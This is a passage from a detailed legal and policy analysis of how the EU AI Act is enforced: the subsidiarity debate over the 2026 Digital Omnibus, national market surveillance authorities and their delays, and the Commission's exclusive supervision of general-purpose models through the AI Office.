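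The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) addresses subsidiarity in two sentences. It argues that because the AI Act was adopted at EU level, "amendments to that Regulation need to be made at EU level". This is enough to justify much of the Omnibus, since only the EU can postpone a deadline it has set or lighten the paperwork its regulation demands of small companies. It does not justify moving oversight to the AI Office. Although only an EU law can do that, the treaty's test is whether national authorities would have done the task well enough. On the Commission's reasoning, any amendment to any EU law would pass the test, however much power it moved to Brussels.

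The Commission also did not carry out an impact assessment. It described the amendments as technical and wrote that there were no policy options worth comparing. These claims are hard to reconcile with the budget section of the same document, where the Commission referred to a "transfer of competences" and estimated that the AI Office would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff for its new tasks, which also included an EU-level scheme for testing AI systems under supervision. Existing staff could fill 15 of these posts. The member states would save money because they would no longer have to oversee the systems concerned. The Commission could have compared at least one alternative, which was to leave supervision where the 2024 Act had put it and pay for more national inspectors.

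The Commission skipped the impact assessment, so it was also not bound by its commitment to publish a subsidiarity grid, a standard set of questions and answers. That commitment applied to politically sensitive or important proposals only when they came with an impact assessment.

### What the parliaments replied in 2026

Italy's lower house examined this reasoning most closely. The Camera dei deputati's *Documento approvato dalla XIV Commissione nell'ambito della verifica di sussidiarietà* (2026), approved by its committee on EU policies on 24 February, called the Commission's justification partly tautological. The committee argued that the fact that a proposal amends existing EU laws, whatever the content and reach of the changes, did not fully show that EU action was necessary. It found this justification out of line with Protocol No 2, which requires qualitative and quantitative indicators,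 and considered the lack of an impact assessment to be in clear conflict with the same provision. It noted that it had made this complaint about several earlier simplification proposals.

Although the chamber criticised the Commission's argument, it concluded that the Omnibus complied with subsidiarity. It also welcomed the move of supervision to the AI Office, on condition that the member states kept a significant role in governing the Act.

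The Italian committee could have gone further and issued a reasoned opinion. In 2021 the Irish parliament sent one against six climate proposals on almost the same ground, that the Commission had not supplied a detailed statement with enough indicators. *Elenco degli atti di indirizzo* (2026), the Italian government's list of parliamentary resolutions, shows that the committee issued a reasoned opinion on company vehicles the same day it cleared the Omnibus, and another in March on a package to integrate the EU's capital markets and their supervision. Its approval of the AI Office's new role therefore looks like a considered choice.

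The Council's records also contain an *Opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2026) attributed to the Italian Senate. It covers the Omnibus and two related proposals and was received on 24 February. The government's list, which covers both houses, shows no Senate resolution on the Omnibus from January to July, so the opinion is probably the lower house's document under the wrong name.

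Dutch senators who raised the AI Office were more suspicious. Two Senate committees sent the Commission questions from several party groups on 4 March, but these do not amount to a joint position. In the Eerste Kamer's *Brief van de voorzitters van de vaste commissies* (2026), members of the GreenLeft–Labour group cited the EU's data protection authorities, who worried that national supervisors would lose powers and independence. These members asked whether national authorities and the AI Office had the staff to check thousands of companies. They also opposed letting the Commission define its own enforcement powers, including fines, through implementing acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts without the full legislative procedure. The radical-right Party for Freedom asked how the AI Office would assess systems independently and by what criteria. One senator asked why, for each part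 of the proposals, national rules or coordination between states would not be enough, which is the central question of subsidiarity.

The Commission replied on 2 June in its *Brief van de Europese Commissie* (2026). It defended the missing impact assessment by arguing that the changes were technical or targeted and that its working methods allow exceptions in very exceptional cases. It also pointed to a long staff paper estimating costs and benefits, and listed delays in setting up supervisory capacity among the problems the Omnibus addressed. But the reply does not mention the AI Office or explain why coordination between national authorities would have fallen short.

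The Bundesrat (2026) did invoke subsidiarity over supervision, but against a different provision, Article 74(3) of the AI Act. This rule gives oversight of AI in products such as machinery and medical devices to the authorities that already inspect those products, unless a member state arranges otherwise within certain limits. In its resolution of 27 March, the Bundesrat asked the EU to delete the rule. It argued that AI built into products needs highly specialised inspectors and that each member state must be free to organise its own market surveillance. How a member state divides this work among its own authorities matters a great deal in Germany, where the federal states carry out much of the market surveillance. The resolution did not object to the AI Office, and it was an ordinary opinion, not a formal subsidiarity complaint.

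In its *Resolution of the Senate* (2026), adopted on 11 February, the Czech Senate objected to dropping the duty to register certain systems whose providers had decided for themselves that they were not high-risk. It feared that this would invite abuse and weaken supervision, but it did not comment on who should supervise. The Senate of the Republic of Poland's *Opinia Komisji Spraw Unii Europejskiej* (2026), from its EU affairs committee, opposed any delay or weakening of companies' duties and did not comment on who should supervise either. The Council also circulated opinions from the Czech Chamber of Deputies (2026) and the Senate of Romania (*Opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality*, 2026), and labelled both as opinions, not reasoned opinions.

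Several of these interventions came too late to change much. The EU institutions reached their political deal on the Omnibus on 7 May, almost four weeks before the Commission answered the Dutch senators. The European Parliament adopted the text on 16 June, and the French Sénat passed its *Résolution européenne* (2026) three days later. The Czech Senate asked its government to report by 30 September on how it had taken the Senate's views into account, but by then the Omnibus had been in force for two months.

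## Enforcement by national authorities as the default

Subsidiarity concerns whether the EU should act at all. Once the EU has made a law, a separate treaty rule normally leaves its application to the member states. The AI Act follows this pattern for most AI systems, but in June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, only nine of the 27 member states had named both kinds of authority that the Act requires.

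### Why the states carry out EU law

Article 291(1) TFEU requires the member states to take the national measures needed to implement binding EU acts. The EU employs few inspectors of its own. For example, when the EU limits the chemicals in toys, national officials buy and test the toys, and national law sets the fines. The Commission can enforce rules against companies itself only where EU law gives it that task.

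Each state also decides which of its bodies enforces EU law. In 1971, in a dispute over Dutch licences for importing fruit, the Court of Justice held that this is a matter for each state's constitution. Germany can therefore leave enforcement of an EU rule to its federal states, while Malta gives the same task to a single office.

States must enforce EU law but may choose how. In 1989 the Court ruled against Greece for failing to pursue traders who had passed off Yugoslav maize as Greek and so avoided an EU import levy. States must treat breaches of EU law as seriously as comparable breaches of national law, and their penalties must be heavy enough to deter. An EU law can also require an independent supervisor. In 2021 the Court found that Germany had let its government decide matters that EU energy law reserves for an independent regulator, in Germany the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur).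 The German government has since chosen the same agency to supervise AI.

The default of national enforcement does not depend on subsidiarity, since member states also carry out EU law in customs and other areas of exclusive EU competence, where subsidiarity does not apply. Subsidiarity becomes relevant to enforcement only when an EU law moves it to the EU level, because that move is itself an EU action that needs justification. Leaving enforcement with the member states needs no such justification, which made it the easy choice for the Commission when it proposed the AI Act in 2021.

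### Product inspectors for AI

For its 2021 proposal, the Commission extended the existing Market Surveillance Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2019/1020) rather than designing a new system of supervision. That regulation gives national inspectors their powers over goods such as toys, machinery and electrical equipment. The final Act also extends it, and under the current text (European Commission, *Article 74*), the word "product" in the regulation includes every AI system within the Act's scope.

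An authority in charge of AI can therefore demand documents, inspect premises without warning and order a recall. It can also buy samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. Article 74 lets it carry out inspections and sampling remotely. For high-risk systems, the article also gives it full access to the data that the provider used for training and testing. The authority can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to check the system against the Act's requirements and has already found that documents and tests are not enough.

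Article 74 also limits the states' choice of authority. By default, the authority that inspects a regulated product also supervises the AI inside it, and the financial supervisor oversees a bank's credit-scoring tool. A state may choose another body in either case if it ensures that the two coordinate. For high-risk systems used in policing, border control, the courts and elections, the supervisor must be the data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence.

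The Commission proposed leaving enforcement to national authorities, even though its own impact assessment had listed their lack of resources and expertise among the problems to solve. The proposal also gave them a harder job, which the Commission estimated would take between one and 25 full-time staff per member state, depending on what the state already had in place.

This is not a contradiction in law, since governments can fix a shortage of inspectors by hiring more. But the EU does not set national budgets, so it can only tell member states to spend enough. The European Commission's *Article 70* requires each authority to have enough permanent staff who between them understand AI technology, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards. Finding such people for authorities in 27 member states is difficult when AI companies are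 competing for them. The Commission's finding could equally have supported a shared EU inspectorate, but its five policy options did not differ in who would do the checking.

Lawmakers later let national authorities call on a shared scientific panel of up to 60 experts. The authorities may have to pay for the experts' time. The AI Omnibus simplified the fees, so that a member state should pay an expert no more than the Commission would in similar circumstances.

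### A dangerous system, from complaint to decision

A hypothetical case shows how the Act's main enforcement procedure works. Suppose that in 2028 a Portuguese company launches software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, and ambulance services in six member states buy it. A patient in Lithuania complains that the software ranks callers with foreign accents too low. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain.

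The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the first steps. Lithuania's market surveillance authority must evaluate the software against all the Act's requirements once it has sufficient reason to think that the software endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the complaint is about discrimination, the authority must also inform and work with the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. If the software does not meet the requirements, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a set deadline of no more than 15 working days.

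Ambulance services elsewhere use the same software, so the authority also tells the Commission and the other member states what it found and what it ordered. The company must correct every copy it has supplied in the EU, including those outside Lithuania.

If the company refuses, the authority must take provisional measures, such as banning the software from the Lithuanian market. It then notifies the Commission and the other states, describing the breach, the risk and the company's arguments. The Commission and the other authorities have three months from that notification to object. If none does, the law treats the ban as justified and authorities in the other states must restrict the software too, so even a small regulator's decision can take effect across the EU.

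Suppose Portugal's authority objects to Lithuania's ban on the software. Under Article 81 of the AI Act, the Commission consults the Lithuanian authority and the company, then decides whether the ban was justified. It has six months from Lithuania's notification, so if Portugal objects on the last permitted day, only three months remain. If the Commission upholds the ban, all member states, including Portugal, must act against the software. If it rejects the ban, Lithuania must lift it. If the fault lies in a technical standard that the company followed, the Commission must also review the standard.

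For practices that the Act bans, other authorities have 30 days to object and the Commission has 60 days from the original notification to decide. The Act sets no time limit for the evaluation that precedes the notification. During a dispute, the provisional ban covers only the state that imposed it, so ambulance services in Portugal could keep using the software for up to six months after Lithuania had stopped.

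Medical devices and other regulated products are exempt from this procedure where their own laws provide equivalent ones. A company may claim that its system is not high-risk even though its intended use is on the Act's list. Under the Act's *Article 80*, an authority that disagrees can order the company to meet the high-risk requirements, and can fine it if it misclassified the system on purpose. Authorities find such claims partly through an EU database in which companies must register them. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have ended this registration, a change the Czech Senate opposed. The final law kept the registration in a shorter form.

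A larger weakness is that the procedure starts only when a national authority acts. The Commission can judge a dispute between states, but Articles 79 to 81 give it no power to open a case itself. If Lithuania's authority had ignored the complaint, the Commission would have had no ban to review. Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, an authority can ask its counterpart in another state to take enforcement measures. The counterpart can refuse if complying would substantially impair its own work, which could often be true of a badly understaffed authority.

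### What the AI Board can and cannot do

The AI Board only advises and coordinates, so it has no role in such a dispute. It spreads technical expertise among the states, as Marcelin notes, and tries to align their administrative practices. It also advises on how to apply the Act, including the rules on general-purpose models, and a standing sub-group brings the market surveillance authorities together. The Board cannot overturn an authority's decision, fine a company or order an authority to open a case.

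Data protection law gives the equivalent board more power, since it can settle disputes between national authorities with binding decisions. When a company operates in several states, that law also makes the authority in the country of its main EU base the lead authority, which handles the case while the others work through it. The AI Act has no lead authority, so any authority can act against a system on sale in its territory, wherever the provider is based. The Portuguese company could face six separate evaluations, but one slow authority could not delay action everywhere.

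Under Article 74, authorities can propose a joint investigation, with or without the Commission, into a category of high-risk systems that presents a serious risk in at least two member states. The AI Office helps to coordinate the investigation, but the article doesn't oblige any authority to join.

The member states have kept control of the Board. The 2021 proposal would have made the Commission its chair, but the final Act gives that role to a member state representative. Under the Board's first rules of procedure (European Commission, 2024), the AI Office attends meetings but does not vote, and Hungary, Poland and Denmark take the chair in turn until the end of 2025. The Board was to agree a lasting procedure for choosing its chair by January 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 18 November, ten months late, the Board endorsed rules for an elected chair with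 a two-year term, starting with its next meeting in early March.

That was the Board's fourth meeting of 2026, according to the European Commission. Members used it partly to compare their experience of market surveillance and the banned practices. In June they had discussed progress in setting up national authorities, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. States can take part without a working authority. Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece, for example, sent ministries or other government offices to the September 2024 meeting, and none had appointed an authority by June 2026.

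### Which states have named their authorities

By 2 August 2025, each member state had to name at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority. The notifying authority approves and monitors the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems before sale. Where a state has several market surveillance authorities, one of them must serve as the single point of contact. The Act barely describes this role. Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* presents Germany's contact point as the central channel to the AI Office and other states' authorities.

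Governments have moved slowly. Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, searched official websites, press reports and legal blogs up to 23 July 2025, days before the deadline. By then, 21 states had not submitted an implementing law, and 13 had not publicly announced any authority. The survey could have missed unpublished decisions, and it relied partly on machine translation. But it may overstate progress, because its 14 known designs included two, for Germany and Bulgaria, that the governments had not endorsed.

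In March 2026, Marcelin found eight contact points on the Commission's public list. An April copy of that list, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, marked three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision. The list is a poor measure of progress because it had no entry for Denmark, Finland, Hungary or Malta, which had all appointed authorities according to a tracker kept by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

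The tracker's count of 17 June 2026, the fullest recent one, lists nine states with both kinds of authority in place: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12, including France, Germany, Poland and Spain, had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two authorities. The remaining six had appointed no authority: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

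Even the nine may not all be complete. The Danish newspaper B.T. reported on 6 August 2026, in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, that Denmark had not yet named its national supervisor and that Danes had no route for complaints. The tracker lists a Danish law, in force since August 2025, that names three market surveillance authorities. Both accounts can be right if that law covers only part of the Act, such as the bans, and not the transparency duties that began in August 2026.

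*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* attributes the delays to slow parliaments, national politics and disputes over which body should get the powers. Luxembourg's government introduced its bill in December 2024, well before the deadline, but it was still a draft in June 2026. Germany held early elections in 2025. In France, ministries reportedly spent months dividing the work. These causes affect many EU laws, so they are likely to recur whenever the EU relies on 27 legislatures to act by the same date.

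By contrast, all 27 states have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. This only required governments to list existing organisations. Naming a market surveillance authority usually requires passing a law, because inspectors need legal powers and each state has to write its own rules on penalties.

The delay in setting up national authorities already has practical effects. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, but the transparency duties and the bans already apply. In a state without an authority, nobody has the job of investigating a company that breaches these duties or bans.

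### One regulator or fifteen

Cyprus has the simplest design. Its Commissioner of Communications is the market surveillance authority, the notifying authority and the contact point. Companies and the public know where to go, and the state can concentrate its few AI specialists there. The drawback is that one telecoms regulator must judge hiring software, exam-marking tools and police systems. A general regulator may lawfully supervise police systems only if it is as independent as a data protection authority. Denmark and Malta have included their data protection authorities among their AI supervisors.

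Ireland gave market surveillance to 15 existing bodies, with the enterprise minister as contact point. A national AI Office was due to take over coordination by August 2026. Finland also spread the work among existing authorities, including those for energy, transport and medicines, and the Dutch government has proposed a similar system with ten authorities. Ireland's medical device inspectors already know hospitals and manufacturers, knowledge that a new AI regulator would take years to build. But each of the 15 bodies needs some AI expertise, and they can all miss a product that crosses sectors.

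Spain created a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the Act was final, and the agency shares supervision with sectoral authorities. Poland also plans a new body. Such an agency can recruit specifically for AI, but it starts without inspectors or experience. Despite its early start, Spain in June 2026 still had only a draft law to name its notifying authority.

Hungary made its Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority. Article 70 requires these authorities to exercise their powers independently and without bias, but a minister whose job is to help businesses grow has a reason to enforce the rules leniently. It is uncertain whether Article 70 rules out a minister, because its wording is weaker than the "complete independence" that data protection law requires.

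Nobody can yet say which design works best, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet and comparable figures on staff and budgets are not available. Member states had to report these figures to the Commission by August 2025, and must do so every two years after that. The Commission passes the reports to the Board, but Article 70 does not require anyone to publish them. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the first high-risk duties apply, which leaves little time to recruit if they show a staff shortage.

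### What the Commission can do about late states

The Commission's main legal tool is the infringement procedure. On its page on market surveillance authorities, it warns that it may use the procedure against states that have named none. The procedure starts with a letter of formal notice, which usually gives the government two months to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission sends a formal demand to comply. This is called a reasoned opinion, like the objections that national parliaments send, but the two are unrelated. The Commission can then take the state to the Court of Justice.

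The Commission can ask for a fine in its first court case against a member state that fails to write a directive into national law. The AI Act is a regulation, so if a state fails to name an authority, the Commission must first win a judgment and can ask for a fine only in a second case, if the state still does not comply. This can take years, and most governments name an authority long before then. In the meantime, the Act gives the Commission no general power to do the missing authority's work.

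By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have opened any infringement case over the national authorities that the AI Act requires. In a similar case, it acted almost 35 months after the deadline. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports that on 19 November the Commission sent letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for not properly naming the authorities that enforce the EU's deforestation law, which they had to do by 30 December 2023. Bulgaria received a letter even though it had named authorities for every product except rubber.

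At the same pace, the Commission would send the first letters about AI authorities in mid-2028, about six months after the Act starts to apply to the listed high-risk uses. The comparison is imperfect because lawmakers had twice postponed the main duties in the deforestation law, which gave the Commission little reason to hurry, and because AI now receives far more political attention. But lawmakers have also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, and until those rules apply, late governments will probably argue that their authorities would have little to do.

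## Why supervision of general-purpose models went to the Commission

The shortage of national authorities does not affect general-purpose models, because the AI Act makes the Commission their only supervisor. The Commission had not proposed this in 2021. Lawmakers agreed on this in the last weeks of 2023, while arguing about how strictly the EU should regulate these models.

### How the rules on models developed

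Because the 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, it had no rules for general-purpose models.

The Council added general-purpose AI to its position of 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the European Commission's *Council of EU*, a summary of that position, some of the requirements for high-risk systems would also have applied to general-purpose technology that companies built into such systems. The Commission would have decided how they applied in an implementing act. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected that such a central question should be settled in the legislative process, not by the EU's administration. The Commission would have gained a say over the rules but not over their enforcement, because the duties applied to systems, which national authorities supervised.

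The Parliament's position of June 2023 covered the models themselves, which it called foundation models. According to a comparison in the records of the Council of the EU, the Parliament set its requirements directly in the law and applied them before anyone built the model into a system on the market. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, document their models and keep the documents available for national authorities. The Parliament also wanted an EU-level AI Office to monitor foundation models and talk regularly with their developers, but without the power to impose fines.

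On 24 October 2023, negotiators from the three institutions moved towards tiered rules, with the strictest duties for the most powerful models. Tech Policy Press's *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* describes this as a change of course for the Parliament, which had planned uniform rules for all foundation models. The strict tier would mostly have affected developers outside Europe.

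Spain, which chaired the Council at the time, then proposed an enforcement plan on 7 November. According to Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the plan gave the Commission exclusive powers to investigate and enforce certain duties, on its own initiative or after a complaint. The Commission could have demanded access to a model, ordered its developer to comply and imposed sanctions. The plan already contained most of the final enforcement scheme.

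Later that month, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in an informal paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology. They rejected "un-tested norms" and the two tiers, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which every developer would publish a model card, a standard description of what a model can do, its limits and its safety tests. They wanted no sanctions at first, but the EU could add them after an observation period and an impact assessment if developers repeatedly broke the code of conduct and did not correct the breaches.

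These governments were hard to ignore because they needed only one more state to block a law in the Council. A blocking minority requires at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population, and France, Germany and Italy together have almost half.

On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The compromise also introduced the term "general-purpose AI model" (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act update*, 2023). Negotiators met again on 27 November but made no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. They resumed talks on 6 December and reached the deal on 8 December. Under the agreed text, as summarised in April 2024 by the law firm Orrick (2024), the Commission would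 have exclusive jurisdiction over the rules on general-purpose models and would delegate the work to the new AI Office.

The three governments lost on their main point, since the Act has two tiers of binding duties. But the Act resembles their paper in some ways, such as the voluntary Code of Practice and a first year in which the duties apply without fines.

### Who asked for a single supervisor

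Commission President Ursula von der Leyen raised the idea at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in early November 2023, less than a week before Spain's plan. She suggested that a European AI Office could deal with the most advanced models, "with responsibility for supervision" (Eunews, 2023), so the Commission was promoting a power that it would itself receive.

Part of the industry had already asked for weaker central supervision. In October, DigitalEurope (2023), an association of technology companies, called for centralised governance so that the rules would apply consistently. It described the roles of the AI Board and the Commission as coordination and advice, which fall well short of the power to investigate and fine the association's members.

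France, Germany and Italy also had a single body in mind. Their paper proposed "an AI governance body" that could help to write guidelines and check the model cards, and to which companies could report breaches by a developer. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* took this to mean a European body. The paper does not specify the level, but a European body is the natural reading, because otherwise 27 national bodies would have checked the same cards. The paper does not ask for national authorities to supervise models.

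### The case for central supervision

Lawmakers did not fully explain in the Act why supervision should be central. The usual argument is that there are few providers, their models affect every member state at once, expertise is scarce, and national enforcement against large technology firms has disappointed.

Advanced models cost so much to train that only a few companies make them, and one supervisor can know each of these companies well. This argument is weaker for ordinary general-purpose models. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission set their indicative threshold at 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the figure for advanced models, which brings in many more developers, some of them small and European. A national authority could probably check whether a developer in its own country had published a summary of its training content. On a strict reading of subsidiarity, the EU would need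 a separate reason to take over that task, but the Act gives the Commission supervision of the whole chapter for both classes of model.

The effects of a general-purpose model reach every member state at once. A serious flaw can appear on the same day in a bank's chatbot in Vienna and a hospital's software in Porto. With 27 national supervisors, a developer could receive 27 requests for the same documents and several conflicting orders. Disputes between the supervisors could take months to settle, as disputes over dangerous AI systems can.

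The case against 27 parallel supervisors does not rule out a single national authority acting for the whole EU. Under a lead-authority rule like the one in data protection law, Ireland would have supervised a large share of the leading developers, because many American technology companies have their main EU base in Dublin.

Lawmakers did not leave supervision of general-purpose models to the member states because national enforcement had a disappointing record. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) recalls the Irish Data Protection Commission's contentious decisions on large technology companies, and how important a European board's power to overrule them became. Novelli and colleagues worried that the AI Board could not do the same if a state interpreted the Act in its own way. Their worry concerned the parts of the Act that member states enforce, but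 it also supports keeping general-purpose models out of those parts. Lawmakers could also copy the Digital Services Act's central enforcement against the largest platforms.

The drafters relied on the need for expertise. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes a rare mix of skills, and few member states could assemble a team to do it. Pooling these experts is sensible, but they could also work for national authorities, as the Act's scientific panel does on request, so their scarcity alone does not explain why the Commission's power had to be exclusive.

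The Commission also has to recruit experts for this work, in competition with some of the world's best-funded companies. Novelli and colleagues noted that the 2024 AI Act required national authorities to have enough money and qualified staff but had no equivalent rule for the AI Office. Lawmakers added one in the AI Omnibus. Under the amended Article 64, the AI Office must receive adequate resources "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the duty depends on what the EU's annual budget allows.

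### What recitals 161 and 162 justify

Recitals 161 and 162 of the Act give different reasons for different powers. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 161* concerns AI systems built on general-purpose models. To avoid overlapping competences, the AI Office should supervise both the model and the system if one company provides both. In all other cases, national authorities "remain responsible" for the systems. National supervision is the default in this recital, and the drafters justified the exception to it.

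Recital 162 of the AI Act says that supervision of general-purpose models should be a competence of the Commission, "to make best use of the centralised Union expertise and synergies at Union level". It does not mention any national role that the Commission would replace, or explain why national authorities would have done the job badly.

Recital 162 covers about half of the treaty's subsidiarity test. Expertise and synergies bear on whether the EU can supervise models better, but the test also requires that the member states cannot do it sufficiently. The reasoning about expertise is also partly circular, because lawmakers expected to create most of that expertise by centralising supervision. The Commission already had some specialists, for example in a centre that studies platforms' algorithms, but it set up the AI Office only on 24 January 2024, after the deal.

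Recital 161 gives a reason to have one supervisor for a product, which is to avoid overlap. But a national authority could be that supervisor, so the recital does not explain why it should be the Commission either. Neither recital contains the word "subsidiarity", which the Act addresses only in the general statement in recital 176. The drafters gave a practical reason for central supervision and assumed that it satisfied the treaty.

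In 2026 the European Union relied on that assumption to refine the AI Office's powers over AI systems. Recital 31 to the Omnibus states as a settled fact that the Commission has exclusive competence over models, and justifies the refinement by the reach and impact of the AI systems "linked to those competences". The Omnibus did not change Articles 88 to 94 or Article 101, which govern the supervision of models.

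### A political bargain?

One could object that the Commission's power came from a political bargain and had little to do with subsidiarity. Lawmakers added the power late, in the same package as the disputed duties. No impact assessment had compared a central supervisor for models with a national one. The Commission, which gained the power, also drafted the November compromise. Taylor Wessing attributes the resistance of Germany, France and Italy to pressure from their AI companies, which suggests that industrial interests mattered more than constitutional principle in that part of the talks.

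Spain proposed exclusive Commission powers on 7 November, before the three governments' paper and the deadlock, so the powers cannot have been a concession to end it. A bargain also requires someone to give something up, and no government seems to have publicly defended national supervision of models. France, Germany and Italy had more to lose than most, since large states can most easily fund their own expert regulators, yet they too proposed a single body, and their dispute was over duties and sanctions.

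This evidence is limited because the institutions negotiate in private and the final talks covered much more than models. The Parliament was also pressing for bans on predictive policing and on several uses of biometric data. Negotiators may have traded one of these points against another without any public record.

The duties seem to be the product of a bargain, while the negotiators seem to have mostly agreed on the choice of supervisor. That agreement was not an application of subsidiarity, which is a legal test and does not depend on whether governments object. But it suggests that a fuller argument about subsidiarity would have led to the same result for advanced models, though it might have left national authorities some role in supervising smaller ones.

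### From an information request to a fine

A case against a model's provider can begin with the AI Office's own monitoring, a request from a national authority, an alert from the scientific panel or a complaint from a downstream provider, which is a company that has built a system on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published two days before the enforcement powers took effect, requires such a company to identify itself, show that it qualifies and explain the suspected breach. A small firm that depends on a large developer for its product may hesitate to identify itself, although a separate whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a provider or deployer.

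The Commission would normally start by requesting documents. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it request the technical documentation that the provider must already keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

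If the provider's documents are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act, after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate an advanced model to investigate systemic risks without first finding the documents insufficient, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can demand access through an API, the interface through which software uses the model, or by other technical means, and it can ask for source code.

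None of these articles lets officials enter a developer's offices to examine a model. In July 2026, the Omnibus gave the AI Office that power, including the right to seal premises and question staff, for the AI systems it supervises, but not for models. When the AI Office investigates a model, it therefore depends on the information and access the company provides. The threat of a fine gives companies a strong reason to cooperate, but it works much less well than a search when officials don't know what to ask for.

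The Commission can then require changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* covers three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as documentation and copyright policy;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about one;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

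Under the article, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but it can take the model off the market without one if the measure is necessary and appropriate. Under the principle of proportionality, the Court would probably expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, so the difference may matter little in practice. If a developer offers commitments during the structured dialogue that would address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

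Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, but Article 101 lets it fine a provider that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a company that deliberately or negligently breaks the rules on models, ignores an information request, answers it misleadingly, refuses access or fails to carry out a measure. As Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, a company can be fined for refusing to hand over documents even if its model turns out to be safe. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026 against any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

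The company has procedural protection at each stage. Before fining it, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the Court of Justice may cancel, lower or raise the fine. Article 94 adds the safeguards of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which normally give a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority imposes a measure.

### What the states can still do

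National authorities cannot investigate a model's provider for breaking the rules on models, but they will often need to know how a model works. Suppose an Austrian authority is examining a high-risk recruitment tool that rejects too many older applicants, and the firm that built it cannot explain why because the cause lies in a model it licenses. Under Article 75 of the AI Act, if the authority has made all appropriate efforts to obtain the information and failed, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, the information it considers relevant, so the Austrian authority has no right to see the whole file.

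Under Article 88(2), reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, a national authority that suspects a problem with the model itself may ask the Commission to use its powers over the provider, where this is necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its own work. The Commission does not have to agree, and the article sets no deadline for a reply. By contrast, since the Omnibus, an authority that reports a suspected breach in an AI system under the AI Office's supervision must be told within four months whether the AI Office will act and, if not, why. Lawmakers did not extend this right to models, where national authorities would need it most because they have no enforcement powers of their own.

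The AI Board gives the member states a collective voice but no veto. The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model but does not have to follow its opinion. After an alert from the scientific panel, the Commission must inform the Board before using its powers, and the AI Office must then report to the Board any measures it takes.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can raise an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for the advanced class. The second ground matters mainly for models below the computing threshold. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 experts if all 60 seats are filled. The alert must name a contact point at the provider and give the relevant facts and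 reasons. Under Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts*, the AI Office can ask for more information and treat the alert as incomplete until it arrives.

Even a complete alert allows the Commission to act but does not oblige it to. Novelli and colleagues note that the Commission alone appoints the panel's members, so the panel is not a channel for the states either. A government that disagrees with the Commission about a model can raise the matter in the Board, ask the Commission to investigate, or sue it in the Court of Justice for failing to act. Such a suit is slow and rarely succeeds when the law leaves the Commission a choice.

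## Why the AI Office is a Commission department and not an agency

The Commission supervises general-purpose models through the AI Office, which sits inside one of its own departments. For specialised work the EU often sets up an agency instead, a separate body with its own legal personality, budget and director, such as the European Medicines Agency. In 2023 the Parliament wanted something close to that for AI but did not get it. EU law would have allowed an AI agency, contrary to a common explanation for this outcome. The 1958 *Meroni* judgment limits the powers that EU institutions may hand to other bodies, which would have restricted an agency but not prevented the EU from creating one.

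### How much power an agency may hold

The treaties mention agencies without listing the powers they may have, so the limits come from the Court of Justice.

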